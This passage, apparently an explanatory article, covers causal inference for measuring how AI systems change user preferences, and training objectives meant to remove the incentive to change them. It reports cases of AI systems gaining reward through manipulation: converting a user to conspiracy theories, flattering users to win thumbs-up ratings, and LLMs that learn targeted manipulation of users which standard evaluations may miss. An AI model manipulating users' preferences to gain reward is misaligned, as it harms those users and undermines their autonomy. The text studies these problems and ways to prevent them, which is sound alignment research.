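# Individual and average effects of AI systems on human preference change

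## Preference trajectories, individual effects and average effects

Chatbots, news feeds and other AI systems can change what their users want, from their taste in music to their politics. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have begun to treat such changes as something to measure and sometimes to limit. Statisticians call the difference between what a person came to want with the system and what the same person would have come to want without it an individual effect. It can't be observed directly, because only one of the two outcomes happens. An experiment on a large group can estimate the average of these differences, called the average effect, but the effect on any one person can remain very uncertain even when the average is known.

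### Preference trajectories

Suppose Ruth opens the same news feed every morning for three months. In the first week she wants local news and football. By the thirteenth week she skips the football and looks for stories about personal finance. The sequence of her preferences over those weeks is her preference trajectory, written θ_i(π), where θ stands for the preferences, i for the person and π for the policy, the rule by which the system picks what to show or say. The notation includes the policy because Ruth's preferences might have developed differently under another feed.

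The symbols come from recent alignment work. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses θ_t for what a person prefers at time t, including momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses θ more broadly, for anything that affects how a person judges the system's actions, including beliefs and moods. Under either definition, researchers can't observe θ directly, so they infer it from clicks, ratings and what people say.

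The feed may not have caused Ruth's new interest. If she also started a better-paid job in week five, the job could have caused it. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) reports data on how preferences change around events like that. In the study, 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences seven times over 13 weeks. Participants also described an experience they had planned for the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those six before and after it. Of the 470 events that took place or were under way, 17.5% came with a large shift, defined as two to five of the six ratings moving by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

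That figure is only a rough estimate for the general population, because participants chose preferences they thought might change and nearly nine in ten worked in data annotation or AI training. The estimate also excludes planned events that did not take place, so it cannot separate the effect of an event from ordinary variation in people's ratings. Still, strong preferences changed within two weeks in a study that did not compare AI policies. Comparing Ruth's preferences in week one and week thirteen therefore combines any effect of the feed with the effects of everything else that happened to her.

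### Why a system can gain by changing what users want

Many AI systems are trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that it collects more reward. If the reward is the user's later approval, the system can get more of it either by serving the preferences the user already has or by shifting the user towards preferences that are easier to serve.

Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob at first hates the idea and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each further exposure at +100. His total is zero after two steps and positive after three, so a system that adds up his scores as he gives them does best by converting him whenever it has more than two steps. In a milder case, Alice asks her assistant to keep her off unhealthy food. The assistant is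 trained on her future satisfaction, which it can raise more by soothing her worries about health than by nagging her. She ends up eating badly but is truly content.

Neither case requires a designer who wants to manipulate anyone. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why one taste may earn a system more reward than another: there may be more content to match it, or a strong taste may produce more engagement than a weak one. If the feed has thousands of finance stories and only a handful about Ruth's town, a reader who likes finance is easier to keep. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) describes the incentive as depending on two links: the content must influence the user's opinion, and the changed opinion must affect the system's reward. Some proposed training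 objectives try to cut the second link by giving an agent no credit for preference changes it caused.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) states that existing reinforcement learning for language models takes account only of immediate preferences and ignores how preferences develop over long periods. A chatbot trained that way lacks Bob's multi-step incentive, but nothing in its training prevents it from changing people. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a production chatbot, describes a problem with training on immediate approval. Users tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and a model trained to predict those presses learns to favour flattery. The chatbot's developers stopped using such signals as a direct training target.

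So the incentive is real under some training schemes and weaker under others, but we can't infer from it how large the influence is. In their recommender paper, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had yet to be measured. Measuring it requires a definition of what the system caused.

### Potential outcomes and the individual effect

"The feed changed Ruth" is an incomplete claim unless we specify what the feed is being compared with. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) states the general principle that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. We call the system under study the agent policy, π, and what it is compared with the baseline policy, π₀. The baseline might be no feed at all, or a feed that picks stories at random, which Carroll and colleagues use to approximate how preferences would shift without a recommender.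 Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor may be the right comparison for educational software. The choice of baseline matters because the same feed could have a large effect on Ruth relative to no feed and hardly any relative to a random one.

A whole trajectory is awkward to do arithmetic with, so take one fact from the end of it. Let Y be 1 if, after three months, the user favours a given topic (personal finance, say) and 0 if not. Each person then has two potential outcomes:

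- Y_i(π), the value that Y would take for person i under the agent policy;
- Y_i(π₀), the value that Y would take for the same person under the baseline policy.

*A Potential Tale of Two by Two Tables from Completely Randomized Experiments* (Ding and Dasgupta, 2015) traces this notation to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and its wider use to Donald Rubin from 1974 on. Each person has both values before anyone decides which policy that person gets.

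The individual effect is the difference Y_i(π) − Y_i(π₀). With a yes-or-no outcome, it is +1 for someone whom the agent policy moves towards the topic, −1 for someone whom it moves away, and 0 for someone whose outcome would be the same either way, whether or not they favour the topic.

Ruth used the feed, so we can observe her Y_i(π), which is a preference for personal finance. We cannot observe her Y_i(π₀), because she did not spend those three months under the baseline. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both responses in the same unit (his word for a person or thing under study), so it is "impossible to observe the effect of t on u", where t is the treatment and u is the unit. In his example, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. The school can see the child's test score after that year, but not the score the same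 child would have had after spending the same year on the standard programme.

Even a complete log of Ruth's clicks would not fill the gap, because it would only describe the history that happened in more detail. Holland stresses the word "observe", however. He allows that assumptions can support a conclusion about the missing value, but warns that the data usually cannot test those assumptions. Others doubt that a definite missing value exists. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider it arguable whether potential outcomes meaningfully exist when nobody could predict them perfectly.

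### The average effect

The average effect is the mean of the individual effects in a population. At first sight it looks just as hopeless, being an average of things nobody can see. Two lines of arithmetic rescue it:

average effect = mean of [Y_i(π) − Y_i(π₀)]

= [mean of Y_i(π)] − [mean of Y_i(π₀)]

The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so the average effect is the difference between the share of people who would favour the topic under the agent policy and the share who would favour it under the baseline. One can learn these two shares from different people, without observing both outcomes for any one person.

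Comparing the average outcomes of two groups estimates the average effect of a policy only if each group represents the whole population. If users pick their own feed, those who choose the agent policy may already have been more interested in finance, so their average outcome would differ from the population's under that policy. A randomized experiment avoids this problem by assigning policies by chance, as with a coin toss. Because the assignment is independent of users' potential outcomes, each group's average estimates the population average under its policy, and the estimate becomes more precise as the group grows. The calculation also assumes that one user's outcome does not depend on which policy other users get. This is reasonable for a private chatbot, but less so for a feed whose users share stories with each other.

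Holland describes the statistical solution as replacing the effect on a specific unit, which nobody can observe, with the average effect over a population, which we can estimate. The average is exactly what a state education director needs when choosing one reading programme for every first grader. But Holland writes that it "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it" to someone asking about one particular child.

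### Two populations with the same average effect

An average effect can omit a lot of information about individual effects. Suppose 50 of 100 users would favour the topic under the baseline policy and 60 would favour it under the agent policy. The average effect is +10 percentage points, but different combinations of individual effects could produce these totals.

In population A, the agent policy moves 10 users towards the topic and nobody away from it.

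| Population A | Would favour it under baseline | Would not favour it under baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would favour it under agent policy | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Would not favour it under agent policy | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

In population B, the agent policy moves 50 users towards the topic and 40 away from it.

| Population B | Would favour it under baseline | Would not favour it under baseline | Total |
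|---|---|---|---|
| Would favour it under agent policy | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Would not favour it under agent policy | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Ding and Dasgupta call this kind of table the Science table, because it holds the facts an experimenter would like to know. The average effect is the number of users the policy moved towards the topic minus the number it moved away, divided by the total number of users. This is (10 − 0)/100 in A and (50 − 40)/100 in B, or +10 points in both. Adding the two numbers instead of subtracting them, then dividing by the total, gives the share of users whom the policy changed. This share is 10% in A and 90% in B, the lowest and highest values that the totals permit.

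Suppose an experiment assigns half the users to each policy, and the counts are percentages of a user base so large that sampling error is negligible. In the agent group 60% favour the topic, compared with 50% in the baseline group. In population A, the 60% consists of 50 points of users who would have favoured the topic anyway and 10 points of users who favour it only because of the agent's policy. In population B, these shares are 10 points and 50 points. The experimenter sees 60% in both cases. Recruiting more users would make the estimates of 60% and 50% more precise, but it would not show how the 60% divides, because that depends on what users in the agent group would have preferred under the baseline policy, which was never observed.

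In the tables, the totals in the margins are the two separate distributions of outcomes, one for each policy, and a randomized experiment reveals both. The four inner cells are the joint distribution of potential outcomes, which gives the share of people with each combination of outcomes under the two policies. With the margins fixed, any one inner cell determines the other three, so the experimenter is missing only one number. Dawid and Senn show that experimental data of this kind only restrict that number to a range. Callaway (2020), in *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data*, makes the same point about workers who lose their jobs. Even if layoffs were random, the data would give the average loss of earnings but not the fraction of workers who earned more because they were laid off.

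An experiment that gives each user only one policy therefore cannot distinguish A from B without assumptions from outside the experiment. *Identification and Estimation of Joint Potential Outcome Distributions from a Single Study* (2025) recovers the inner cells from one randomized study by making two assumptions beyond randomization.

Populations A and B are extreme, but very different individual effects can produce the same average effect with other numbers too. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers a website test in which half the users shown the old version click, and so do half of those shown the new one, so the average effect is zero. The new version may have affected nobody, or it may have won over every user who would not have clicked and put off every user who would have. Choi (2024), in *Agnostic Characterization of Interference in Randomized Experiments*, gives an example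 with success rates of 80% with treatment and 40% without. These rates are consistent with a treatment that affects 40 people in 100 and also with one that affects 80.

The difference between the populations is large for Ruth, who used the agent policy and favours the topic. Of the 60 people in her position, 10 favour the topic because of the policy in population A (one in six), compared with 50 in population B (five in six). An objective that gives an agent no credit for interests it created would have to give credit for most users like Ruth in A but only a minority in B, even though the experimental results are identical.

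Assuming that the policy affected every user equally would not help either. With a yes-or-no outcome, the effect on each user in either population must be +1, 0 or −1. A uniform effect would therefore give an average of +100, 0 or −100 points, but the average here is +10.

A limit on influence can also fail to reflect how many people a policy changes. Kanwal and Tran propose capping the distance between a person's expected preferences under the agent policy and under the baseline. If a company computed those expectations by averaging over its users, populations A and B would get the same score, even though the policy changed one user in ten in one population and nine in ten in the other.

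## Training objectives that discount preference change caused by the agent

Even if a company rewards its feed only for clicks, the feed can still increase its reward by changing Ruth's tastes, because her tastes affect what she clicks. The company could instead decide which tastes are good for her and reward the feed for encouraging them, but many users would object to that even more. Several researchers have proposed objectives that count the reward a system earns by serving a user but not the reward it earns by changing the user. To separate the two, a designer needs a value for the preferences Ruth would have had if the feed had behaved differently, and the proposals differ mainly in where that value comes from.

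The problem also arises with chatbots. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes simulated experiments in which language models trained to get positive user feedback, such as a thumbs-up, learned to manipulate particular users. Standard evaluations may not detect this manipulation.

### Delicate state and control incentives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides an agent's environment into two parts. The delicate state, Z, is the part that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate with bad results. The robust state, S, is everything else. For a news feed, Z would be a user's preferences, while S might include the stories available and how often the user opens the app.

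A reward can be hard to specify because people don't agree on how to rank the possibilities, as with political views, or because they agree on a ranking but don't trust the designers to write it down. The law may also forbid the reward, as it might if a trading program were rewarded for moving the price of a share.

Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to find out when an agent gains by acting on Z. The diagram's nodes are the agent's decision, each reward, and other variables in the environment, and its arrows show which of these affect which. An agent acting optimally has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its expected reward would change were that variable to take the value it would have had under a different action. Such an incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to a reward.

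Ruth's feed has at least two such chains. The story it shows today affects her tastes, which affect whether she clicks next week. Her tastes also affect how often she opens the app, which affects her clicks too. Farquhar and colleagues break both chains by removing the arrows that lead *into* the delicate state, in this case her tastes, from the current decision onwards. Removing the arrows that lead out of her tastes would also break both chains, but the feed would then ignore what she likes. With their method, the feed can still respond to Ruth's tastes. It also still affects them in the real world, but the calculation used for training leaves that effect out, so training gives the feed no reward for changing them.

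### The path-specific objective

Without the arrows into Z, the calculation needs some other source for Ruth's later tastes. Farquhar and colleagues use the tastes she would have had if the agent had taken a default action. Their path-specific objective for an action a is, up to a constant,

U(a, π, Z_ā)

where U is the total reward, π is the policy the agent will follow afterwards, ā is the default action and Z_ā is the course the delicate state would have taken under ā. The robust state develops as it would after a, while the delicate state develops as it would after ā.

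Suppose Ruth currently clicks on one in five finance stories and two in five local ones. A month of heavy finance coverage would raise her click rate on finance stories to three in five, while the default action would leave both rates unchanged. An agent trained on ordinary reward may show her the extra finance stories, because the clicks gained afterwards can outweigh those lost during the month. The path-specific objective still scores every later finance story at the original rate of one click in five, so local news scores higher throughout and the agent gains nothing by increasing her interest in finance.

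Z_ā is the individual counterfactual, the course Ruth's preferences would have taken under the baseline, which nobody observed. The formal definition keeps chance events the same in the actual and default histories. If Ruth got a better-paid job in week five, she gets it in the default history too, and Z_ā includes any interest in finance that the job would have given her anyway. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot determine path-specific effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions.

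They suggest three ways to fill the gap. The most principled is a policy baseline, in which the designer picks a policy that seems trustworthy, simulates how the delicate state would evolve under it, and uses the result. The designer therefore has to work out how Ruth's tastes would develop with a feed she is not using. The simulation draws from a distribution of possible futures for someone in her current state, so it is only as specific to Ruth as the description of that state.

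A state baseline replaces the simulated policy with a rule for how preferences change without the agent's influence, such as "people slowly become more attached to their favourite topic". This doesn't require reconstructing an alternative history for Ruth in particular, but the rule is still an assumption.

The simplest choice is a fixed state, which holds the delicate state at its value before the action. It requires only a measurement taken beforehand, such as a survey of Ruth's interests before she opens the feed, and no counterfactual. However, the calculation ignores all later change, whatever its cause. If Ruth was surveyed in January and her new job made her curious about pensions in February, the feed would get no credit for helping her with pensions until somebody surveyed her again. Farquhar and colleagues recommend this baseline where they expect little change.

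In all three cases, the value used for Z must not depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly, or the control incentive comes back. They argue that each method removes the incentive even when its estimate of Z_ā is inaccurate.

### An agent that will not push, but will take advantage

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but opens the short path.

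An ordinary agent pushes the person off the short path and then takes it, for a total reward of 10. For the path-specific agent, the person's position is delicate state, so the agent calculates reward as if the person were always on the short path. Pushing the person therefore doesn't make the short path worth anything in this calculation, and the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

In a second version, the agent takes a random action a tenth of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. When this happens, the person's measured position at the agent's next decision is "in the river", and the agent takes the short path. Its average reward rises to 1.43. The researchers also scored all the agents with a penalty of 11 for barging, which the designers of a real system might not know how to write. With this penalty, the ordinary agent gets −1, the path-specific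 agent gets 1, and the version that takes random actions gets 0.9.

Farquhar and colleagues often want this kind of responsiveness, since an agent should adapt when its surroundings change. It is awkward for preferences, though, because if the feed accidentally makes Ruth keen on finance and the company then measures her tastes again, the feed will make full use of the new interest. The objective gives the feed no reason either to create the interest or to avoid creating it.

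### Less drift, but still some

The second test used a simulated recommender that David Krueger and colleagues built. It contains ten types of user and ten types of article. The system earns a reward of 1 for each click, users who click become more likely to return, and all users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. Every few steps, copies of the best-performing systems replace the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought a service may fairly win loyalty by being good.

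They tried all three baselines: a recommender that picks articles at random, a rule that slightly strengthens each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step, and the users' initial preferences. Over 100 runs, each baseline reduced the drift in preferences by the end of training, and the random recommender did marginally better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

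Preferences still drifted, even under a recommender that chose at random and learned nothing, because the simulated users always come to like what they see. Whether or not it has an incentive to change preferences, an accurate recommender changes them faster than a random one because it shows people the same topics repeatedly.

Such an objective is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at the state are unlikely to harm it. They compare a manipulable but stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others pull them in many directions. But they also note that if the content a user finds most interesting would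 radicalise them, a feed designed only to be interesting will do so anyway.

One bad example can show that a system is unstable, but there is no clear way to prove that one is stable. Farquhar and colleagues treat stability as a matter of degree, to be measured empirically. They built their simulation to be unstable, so it provides little evidence of how much drift would remain among real readers.

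### Scoring one history's choices by another history's preferences

In their recommender paper, Carroll and colleagues keep the ordinary reward and add a penalty. They represent each item as a list of numbers, x, and a user's preferences as another list, u. The user's engagement with an item is uᵀx, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. If Ruth's preferences are 0.9 for finance and 0.1 for football, her engagement with a pure finance story is 0.9.

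Now suppose that with a safe feed, her preferences would have been 0.3 for finance and 0.7 for football. The same story would then be worth only 0.3. The penalty is the difference, 0.6, and in general it is

D = Σ_t E[(x_t^π)ᵀ u_t^π − (x_t^π)ᵀ u_t^safe]

Here x_t^π is the item the user chose at time t under the agent policy π, u_t^π is the user's preferences at that time, and u_t^safe is what those preferences would have been under the safe policy. E is the expected value.

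Carroll and colleagues use two versions of u_t^safe. One is the user's initial preferences, u_0. The other is the natural preference shift, meaning the way the user's preferences would have developed without the recommender's influence. Ideally this would describe a user who could see and absorb all the available content, but no such user exists, hence their use of a random feed as the baseline. Subtracting both penalties from ordinary engagement and rescaling gives the training objective

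E[(x_t^π)ᵀ u_t^π + ν₁ (x_t^π)ᵀ u_0 + ν₂ (x_t^π)ᵀ u_t^rnd]

summed over time, where "rnd" marks the random recommender and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights that the designer chooses. In effect, three versions of the user score every item: the present one, the original one, and the one who would have used the random feed. The first term still rewards the system for making the user easier to please, so the incentive to change preferences remains, and the other two terms work against it.

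The last term multiplies x_t^π, Ruth's choice while using the trained feed, by u_t^rnd, the preferences she would have had if she had used the random feed instead. Carroll and colleagues say that penalised training requires estimating what each user's preferences would have been under the safe policy.

The averages for each feed are not enough to calculate this term. Imagine a large group of users who start with the same preferences. With the random feed, half would come to care only about finance and half only about football. With the trained feed, half choose finance stories and half choose football. If those who choose finance would also have come to care about finance with the random feed, the term averages 1. If they would have come to care about football instead, it averages 0. Multiplying the average choice by the average preference gives one half in both cases. As with populations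 A and B, a randomized experiment could not distinguish the two cases, though the penalty should be zero in one and large in the other.

The term with u_0 avoids this difficulty because the user's initial preferences precede both histories. Like its counterpart, the fixed state, it has the drawback of treating all later preference change as suspect. Carroll and colleagues call it a very crude proposal.

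Even if we knew both histories perfectly, D would miss some preference changes because it covers only the items the user chose. Suppose the feed shows Ruth only finance stories, which she would have liked just as much anyway, and she loses her love of football as a result. She values the finance stories equally in both histories, so the penalty is zero.

Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users. When they knew exactly how those users' preferences changed, adding the two terms lowered total engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 and raised the value of the chosen items under the random-feed preferences from −1.09 to 4.57. They also trained a model to estimate the missing preferences from click histories, as a company with real users would have to. They warn that the penalty is conservative, since it can penalize a harmless change merely because nobody listed it as safe.

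### Eight answers to the question of whose preferences count

Both proposals take it for granted that the preferences from an undisturbed history are the right ones to serve. Carroll and colleagues examined that assumption in their 2024 paper on changing and influenceable reward functions. Their formal model is the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. A DR-MDP has five parts:

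- a set of states s;
- a set Θ of cognitive states θ (the person's preferences, beliefs and moods);
- a set of actions a;
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state;
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state.

An agent's action can therefore change the standard by which the person judges it. If one policy is best under every reward function R_θ the person could come to have, the designer can use that policy. Otherwise the model is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide which evaluations count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make this decision.

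| Objective | Evaluation that counts at each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Favours converting people to tastes that score higher |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock early preferences in, and can still change the person |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had if the agent did nothing | Rules out improving on that course, and can still change the person |
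| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, using only policies that leave the distribution of preference trajectories unchanged | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that moment, looking one step ahead | Still favours clickbait, and makes the agent less capable |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation chosen as correct | Somebody must choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
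| ParetoUD | All of them: each must rate the policy at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

They conclude that each of the eight either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The fourth row is the closest to the objectives described above, and they show how it fails with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. Left alone, he never pursues it. His assistant could motivate him to, but once he lived as a poet he would hate it.

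If the assistant does nothing, Derek stays ambitious, so the natural shifts objective evaluates every step by his ambitious preferences. The poet's life scores highly by those preferences, so the assistant pushes him into it and keeps him there, even though he now scores each step at −10. The objective leaves his changed preferences out of the reward, so the assistant can't gain reward from them, but it also isn't penalized for making him miserable.

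ParetoUD avoids this outcome. The name combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability", meaning that no version of the person would prefer inaction. It still allows some influence. If Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the undecided, cooking and teaching versions of Taylor all agree that staying undecided is worst, the assistant may encourage either career. The assistant must do nothing when the versions disagree more sharply, as in Bob's case with the conspiracy theories.

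Carroll and colleagues also argue that no general formula is likely to determine when a system should influence someone's preferences. In their example, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to get off the couch. She does not want nudges when she is tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she will be tired. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so a rule that uses only the states, actions and scores cannot support the view that the system should leave Bob alone but get Diana moving.

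All of these cases are small invented examples with reward values that Carroll and colleagues chose. They prove that each objective can fail, which is enough for the conclusion, but they don't show how often it would fail in a real product.

The 2024 model also handles the missing history differently from the penalty. Its natural shifts objective weights each cognitive state by its probability under inaction, regardless of what happened under the agent policy. For the finance and football readers, the weight would be one half in both cases. The model similarly defines a policy as influencing the person if it leads to a different distribution of preference trajectories than inaction would. If a company applied that test across users who start out alike, a feed would pass as having no influence even if it turned everyone who would have chosen finance towards football, and everyone who would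 have chosen football towards finance.

### Later proposals and tests on real users

Kanwal and Tran propose capping the divergence of expected preferences, both at each step and in total over time. They leave open how to measure the divergence and where to set the caps. They also doubt that undisturbed preferences always deserve protection. They argue that where someone's existing course reflects addiction or discrimination, a system may need to intervene, and a no-intervention baseline is a poor standard for judging it.

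*MONA* (2025) avoids the need to estimate a counterfactual baseline. It applies the control-incentive criterion to agents that optimise one step at a time, with approval of each action replacing long-term reward. It proves that such an agent has a control incentive over the state immediately after its action but not over later states, whereas an ordinary agent has one over all of them. However, influence that is rewarded immediately remains possible. In the clickbait example of Carroll and colleagues, a misleading headline gets its click immediately and the reader is disillusioned later, so optimising over a longer horizon can discourage such headlines. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies whole populations rather than single users, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with social networks and a changing environment.

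None of the work described here tests objectives that discount preference change on real users. Farquhar and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues used simulated users, and Kanwal and Tran offer a formal sketch without experiments. Carroll and colleagues say they tested their penalty in simulation because one cannot tell from old click logs how users would respond to a new recommender, and because users' true preferences are never observable in real interactions.

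## Why repeated tests on one person do not reveal the missing history

Nobody can give Ruth two different feeds over the same three months, but a company could give her one after the other. She might use the agent's feed in March and a random feed in April, and report at the end of each month how much she cares about personal finance. People often learn about causes this way, as when they flick a switch to see whether it controls a light. Holland uses this example to show that the method depends on assumptions. If the light had already been flickering, flicking the switch once would prove little.

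### Two assumptions behind the light switch

A researcher can measure an individual effect by testing one person twice if two assumptions hold. The first is temporal stability, which means that a treatment gives the same result whenever someone applies it. The second is causal transience, which means that neither an earlier treatment nor measuring its result changes the person enough to affect the next result. Under these assumptions, the researcher can apply the baseline, measure the result, apply the agent policy and measure again. The difference between the two measurements is the individual effect.

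Ruth's case probably violates both. Her new job could raise her interest in finance between March and April whichever feed she used, and the March feed could still affect what she wants in April. Causal transience can fail even if the feed has no lasting effect, because a March survey with ten questions about pensions might start her thinking about them.

Holland's alternative is to assume that two units would respond identically to the same treatment, give each a different one and compare the results. Laboratory scientists make this assumption plausible by preparing samples until they look alike in every relevant way, but they cannot prove it. A company could match Ruth with a reader of the same age and click history, but the two could still differ in ways the company never recorded.

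Records from before the treatment can help a little. Callaway uses workers' past earnings to narrow the range of possible effects of losing a job. For the worker at the tenth percentile, who fared worse than 90% of the others, the estimated loss narrows from 26–96% of earnings to 46–89%. The calculation assumes that, had people kept their jobs, the link between their earnings in one period and the next would have stayed the same over time. The calculation still doesn't give the loss for any particular worker.

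### Single-patient trials

Medical researchers have long tested treatments on the same person in turn. In a crossover trial, each participant receives both treatments in different periods. An N-of-1 trial switches a single patient back and forth, usually several times and in a random order. Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*, work out what such a trial can establish. Their simplest model is

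Y_k = f(A_k, U, ε_k)

where Y_k is the outcome in period k, A_k is the treatment in that period, U is everything about the person that affects all the periods, and ε_k is chance events that affect only that one. The function f stays the same throughout. Past treatments and past outcomes do not appear in it, so they have no influence on the present.

Under this model, the average outcome in treated periods minus the average in untreated periods is an unbiased estimate of the effect for that person. If the outcome varies equally with and without treatment, the variance of the estimate is about σ²/[tα(1 − α)], where σ² is the variance of the outcome, t is the number of periods and α is the share of periods that are treated. The estimate is therefore more precise when the trial is longer and treated and untreated periods are evenly split.

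Even this estimate is an average of what would happen to someone with Ruth's characteristics across the chance events that might befall her. It equals the difference between her two potential outcomes in a given month only if chance plays no part. For a patient choosing a painkiller, the estimate is still far more useful than an average over strangers. *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* (2026) proposes using N-of-1 trials to check AI health advice. The model would suggest a treatment, and the trial would test whether it works for that patient. Such a trial would measure the effect of the treatment, but not how talking to the model changed what the patient wanted.

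Carryover occurs when the effect of one treatment lasts into the next period. The usual remedy is a washout, a gap that lets the effect disappear before the next treatment starts. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes a trial of how sleep deprivation affects blood sugar. Each of its eight periods had one night of either short or normal sleep, followed by two nights of normal sleep. The first analysis found a small rise in blood sugar after short nights, but the rise was no longer statistically discernible after the researchers adjusted their model. So one person's results can depend on the choice of model even when the washout is easy.

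Researchers can sometimes use biology to decide how long to wait. *Instrumental Variable Approach to Estimating Individual Causal Effects in N-of-1 Trials* (2023) limits the carryover from alcohol to one day, because the body usually clears alcohol within 12 hours. But Piccininni and colleagues consider a trial of two vaccines that both give lifelong immunity. Once a patient has received the first, researchers cannot learn from that patient what the second would have done alone. Daza notes a similar problem in education, where a student may be unable to unlearn a skill.

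A lasting change in preferences persists like the effect of a vaccine, whereas the effect of alcohol wears off. An N-of-1 trial might show how a chatbot affects what Ruth wants to eat tonight, since that could reset by tomorrow. But if the chatbot changed her politics or her career plans, the change would carry over into the next test period, which the trial must prevent. There is some evidence that such changes outlast their cause. In an experiment on X's feed algorithm, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that after the algorithm was switched off, users kept following political activist accounts they had found through it.

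### What carryover does to the comparison

Suppose we measure Ruth's interest in finance on a scale from 0 to 1. She starts at 0.50 and, without the agent, would drift up by 0.02 a month, reaching 0.52 after one month and 0.54 after two. She uses the agent's feed in month one, which adds 0.10, and the baseline feed in month two. A share ρ of the added interest persists through month two. The difference between the "on" and "off" readings is

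0.62 − (0.54 + 0.10ρ) = 0.08 − 0.10ρ

| Share that persists (ρ) | After month one, agent on | After month two, agent off | On minus off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.64 | −0.02 |

The true effect in month one is 0.10 in every row, but the estimated effect falls as more of the true effect persists. If none of it persists, the estimate is slightly too low because of the drift. If all of it persists, the agent appears to have reduced Ruth's interest in finance.

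We also can't tell from the readings which row applies. The readings in the last row would be the same if Ruth's interest had been drifting up by 0.07 a month and the agent had added only 0.05, all of which vanished at once. She would again be at 0.62 after month one and 0.64 after month two.

Switching the agent on and off more times corrects for drift but not for persistent effects. Suppose the company turns the agent on for a month, off for two months and on for another month. If the effect ends whenever the agent is off, the average reading is 0.65 with the agent on and 0.55 with it off, and the difference is the correct effect of 0.10. If the first month's effect persists in full and the last month adds nothing new, both averages are 0.65 and the effect appears to be zero.

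A washout period between tests would help only if the effect faded. If half of it disappeared each month, about 0.01 would remain after three months. But researchers would have to know how fast it faded, and Ruth's life would keep changing while they waited.

The company could avoid carryover from the agent by starting with the baseline feed and switching to the agent only once. Ruth would then go from 0.52 to 0.64, a difference of 0.12 that combines the agent's effect of 0.10 with drift of 0.02. Several months of baseline readings would let the company estimate the drift and subtract it. Daza also describes multiple-baseline designs, in which participants start the treatment at different times. This can help separate the treatment's effect from events that affect everyone at once. But for Ruth, the company would still be assuming that her earlier trend would have continued without the agent.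 If she changed jobs in the month of the switch, that projection would not account for the job's effect.

### Modelling the carryover

Statisticians can sometimes estimate carryover instead of waiting for it to disappear. Piccininni and colleagues extend their model so that last period's treatment and outcome can affect this period's, which allows indirect effects to last indefinitely. A trial on one person can still identify the effect of always being treated compared with never, if three conditions hold. The person must receive each treatment at least twice in a row, researchers must measure the changing circumstances that affect several outcomes, and the rules linking one period to the next must stay the same.

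They warn that a trial of limited length may never produce all the combinations of treatment and outcome that the calculation needs. This could be a serious problem for studying preferences. To work out Ruth's history without the agent, researchers would need to observe repeatedly how her interest in finance develops from a low level under the baseline feed. If one month with the agent's feed made her permanently keen on finance, they could no longer observe her starting from a low level.

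Liang and Recht (2023), in *Randomization Inference When N Equals One*, use a different model:

y_t = g₀x_t + g₁x_{t−1} + g₂x_{t−2} + … + e_t

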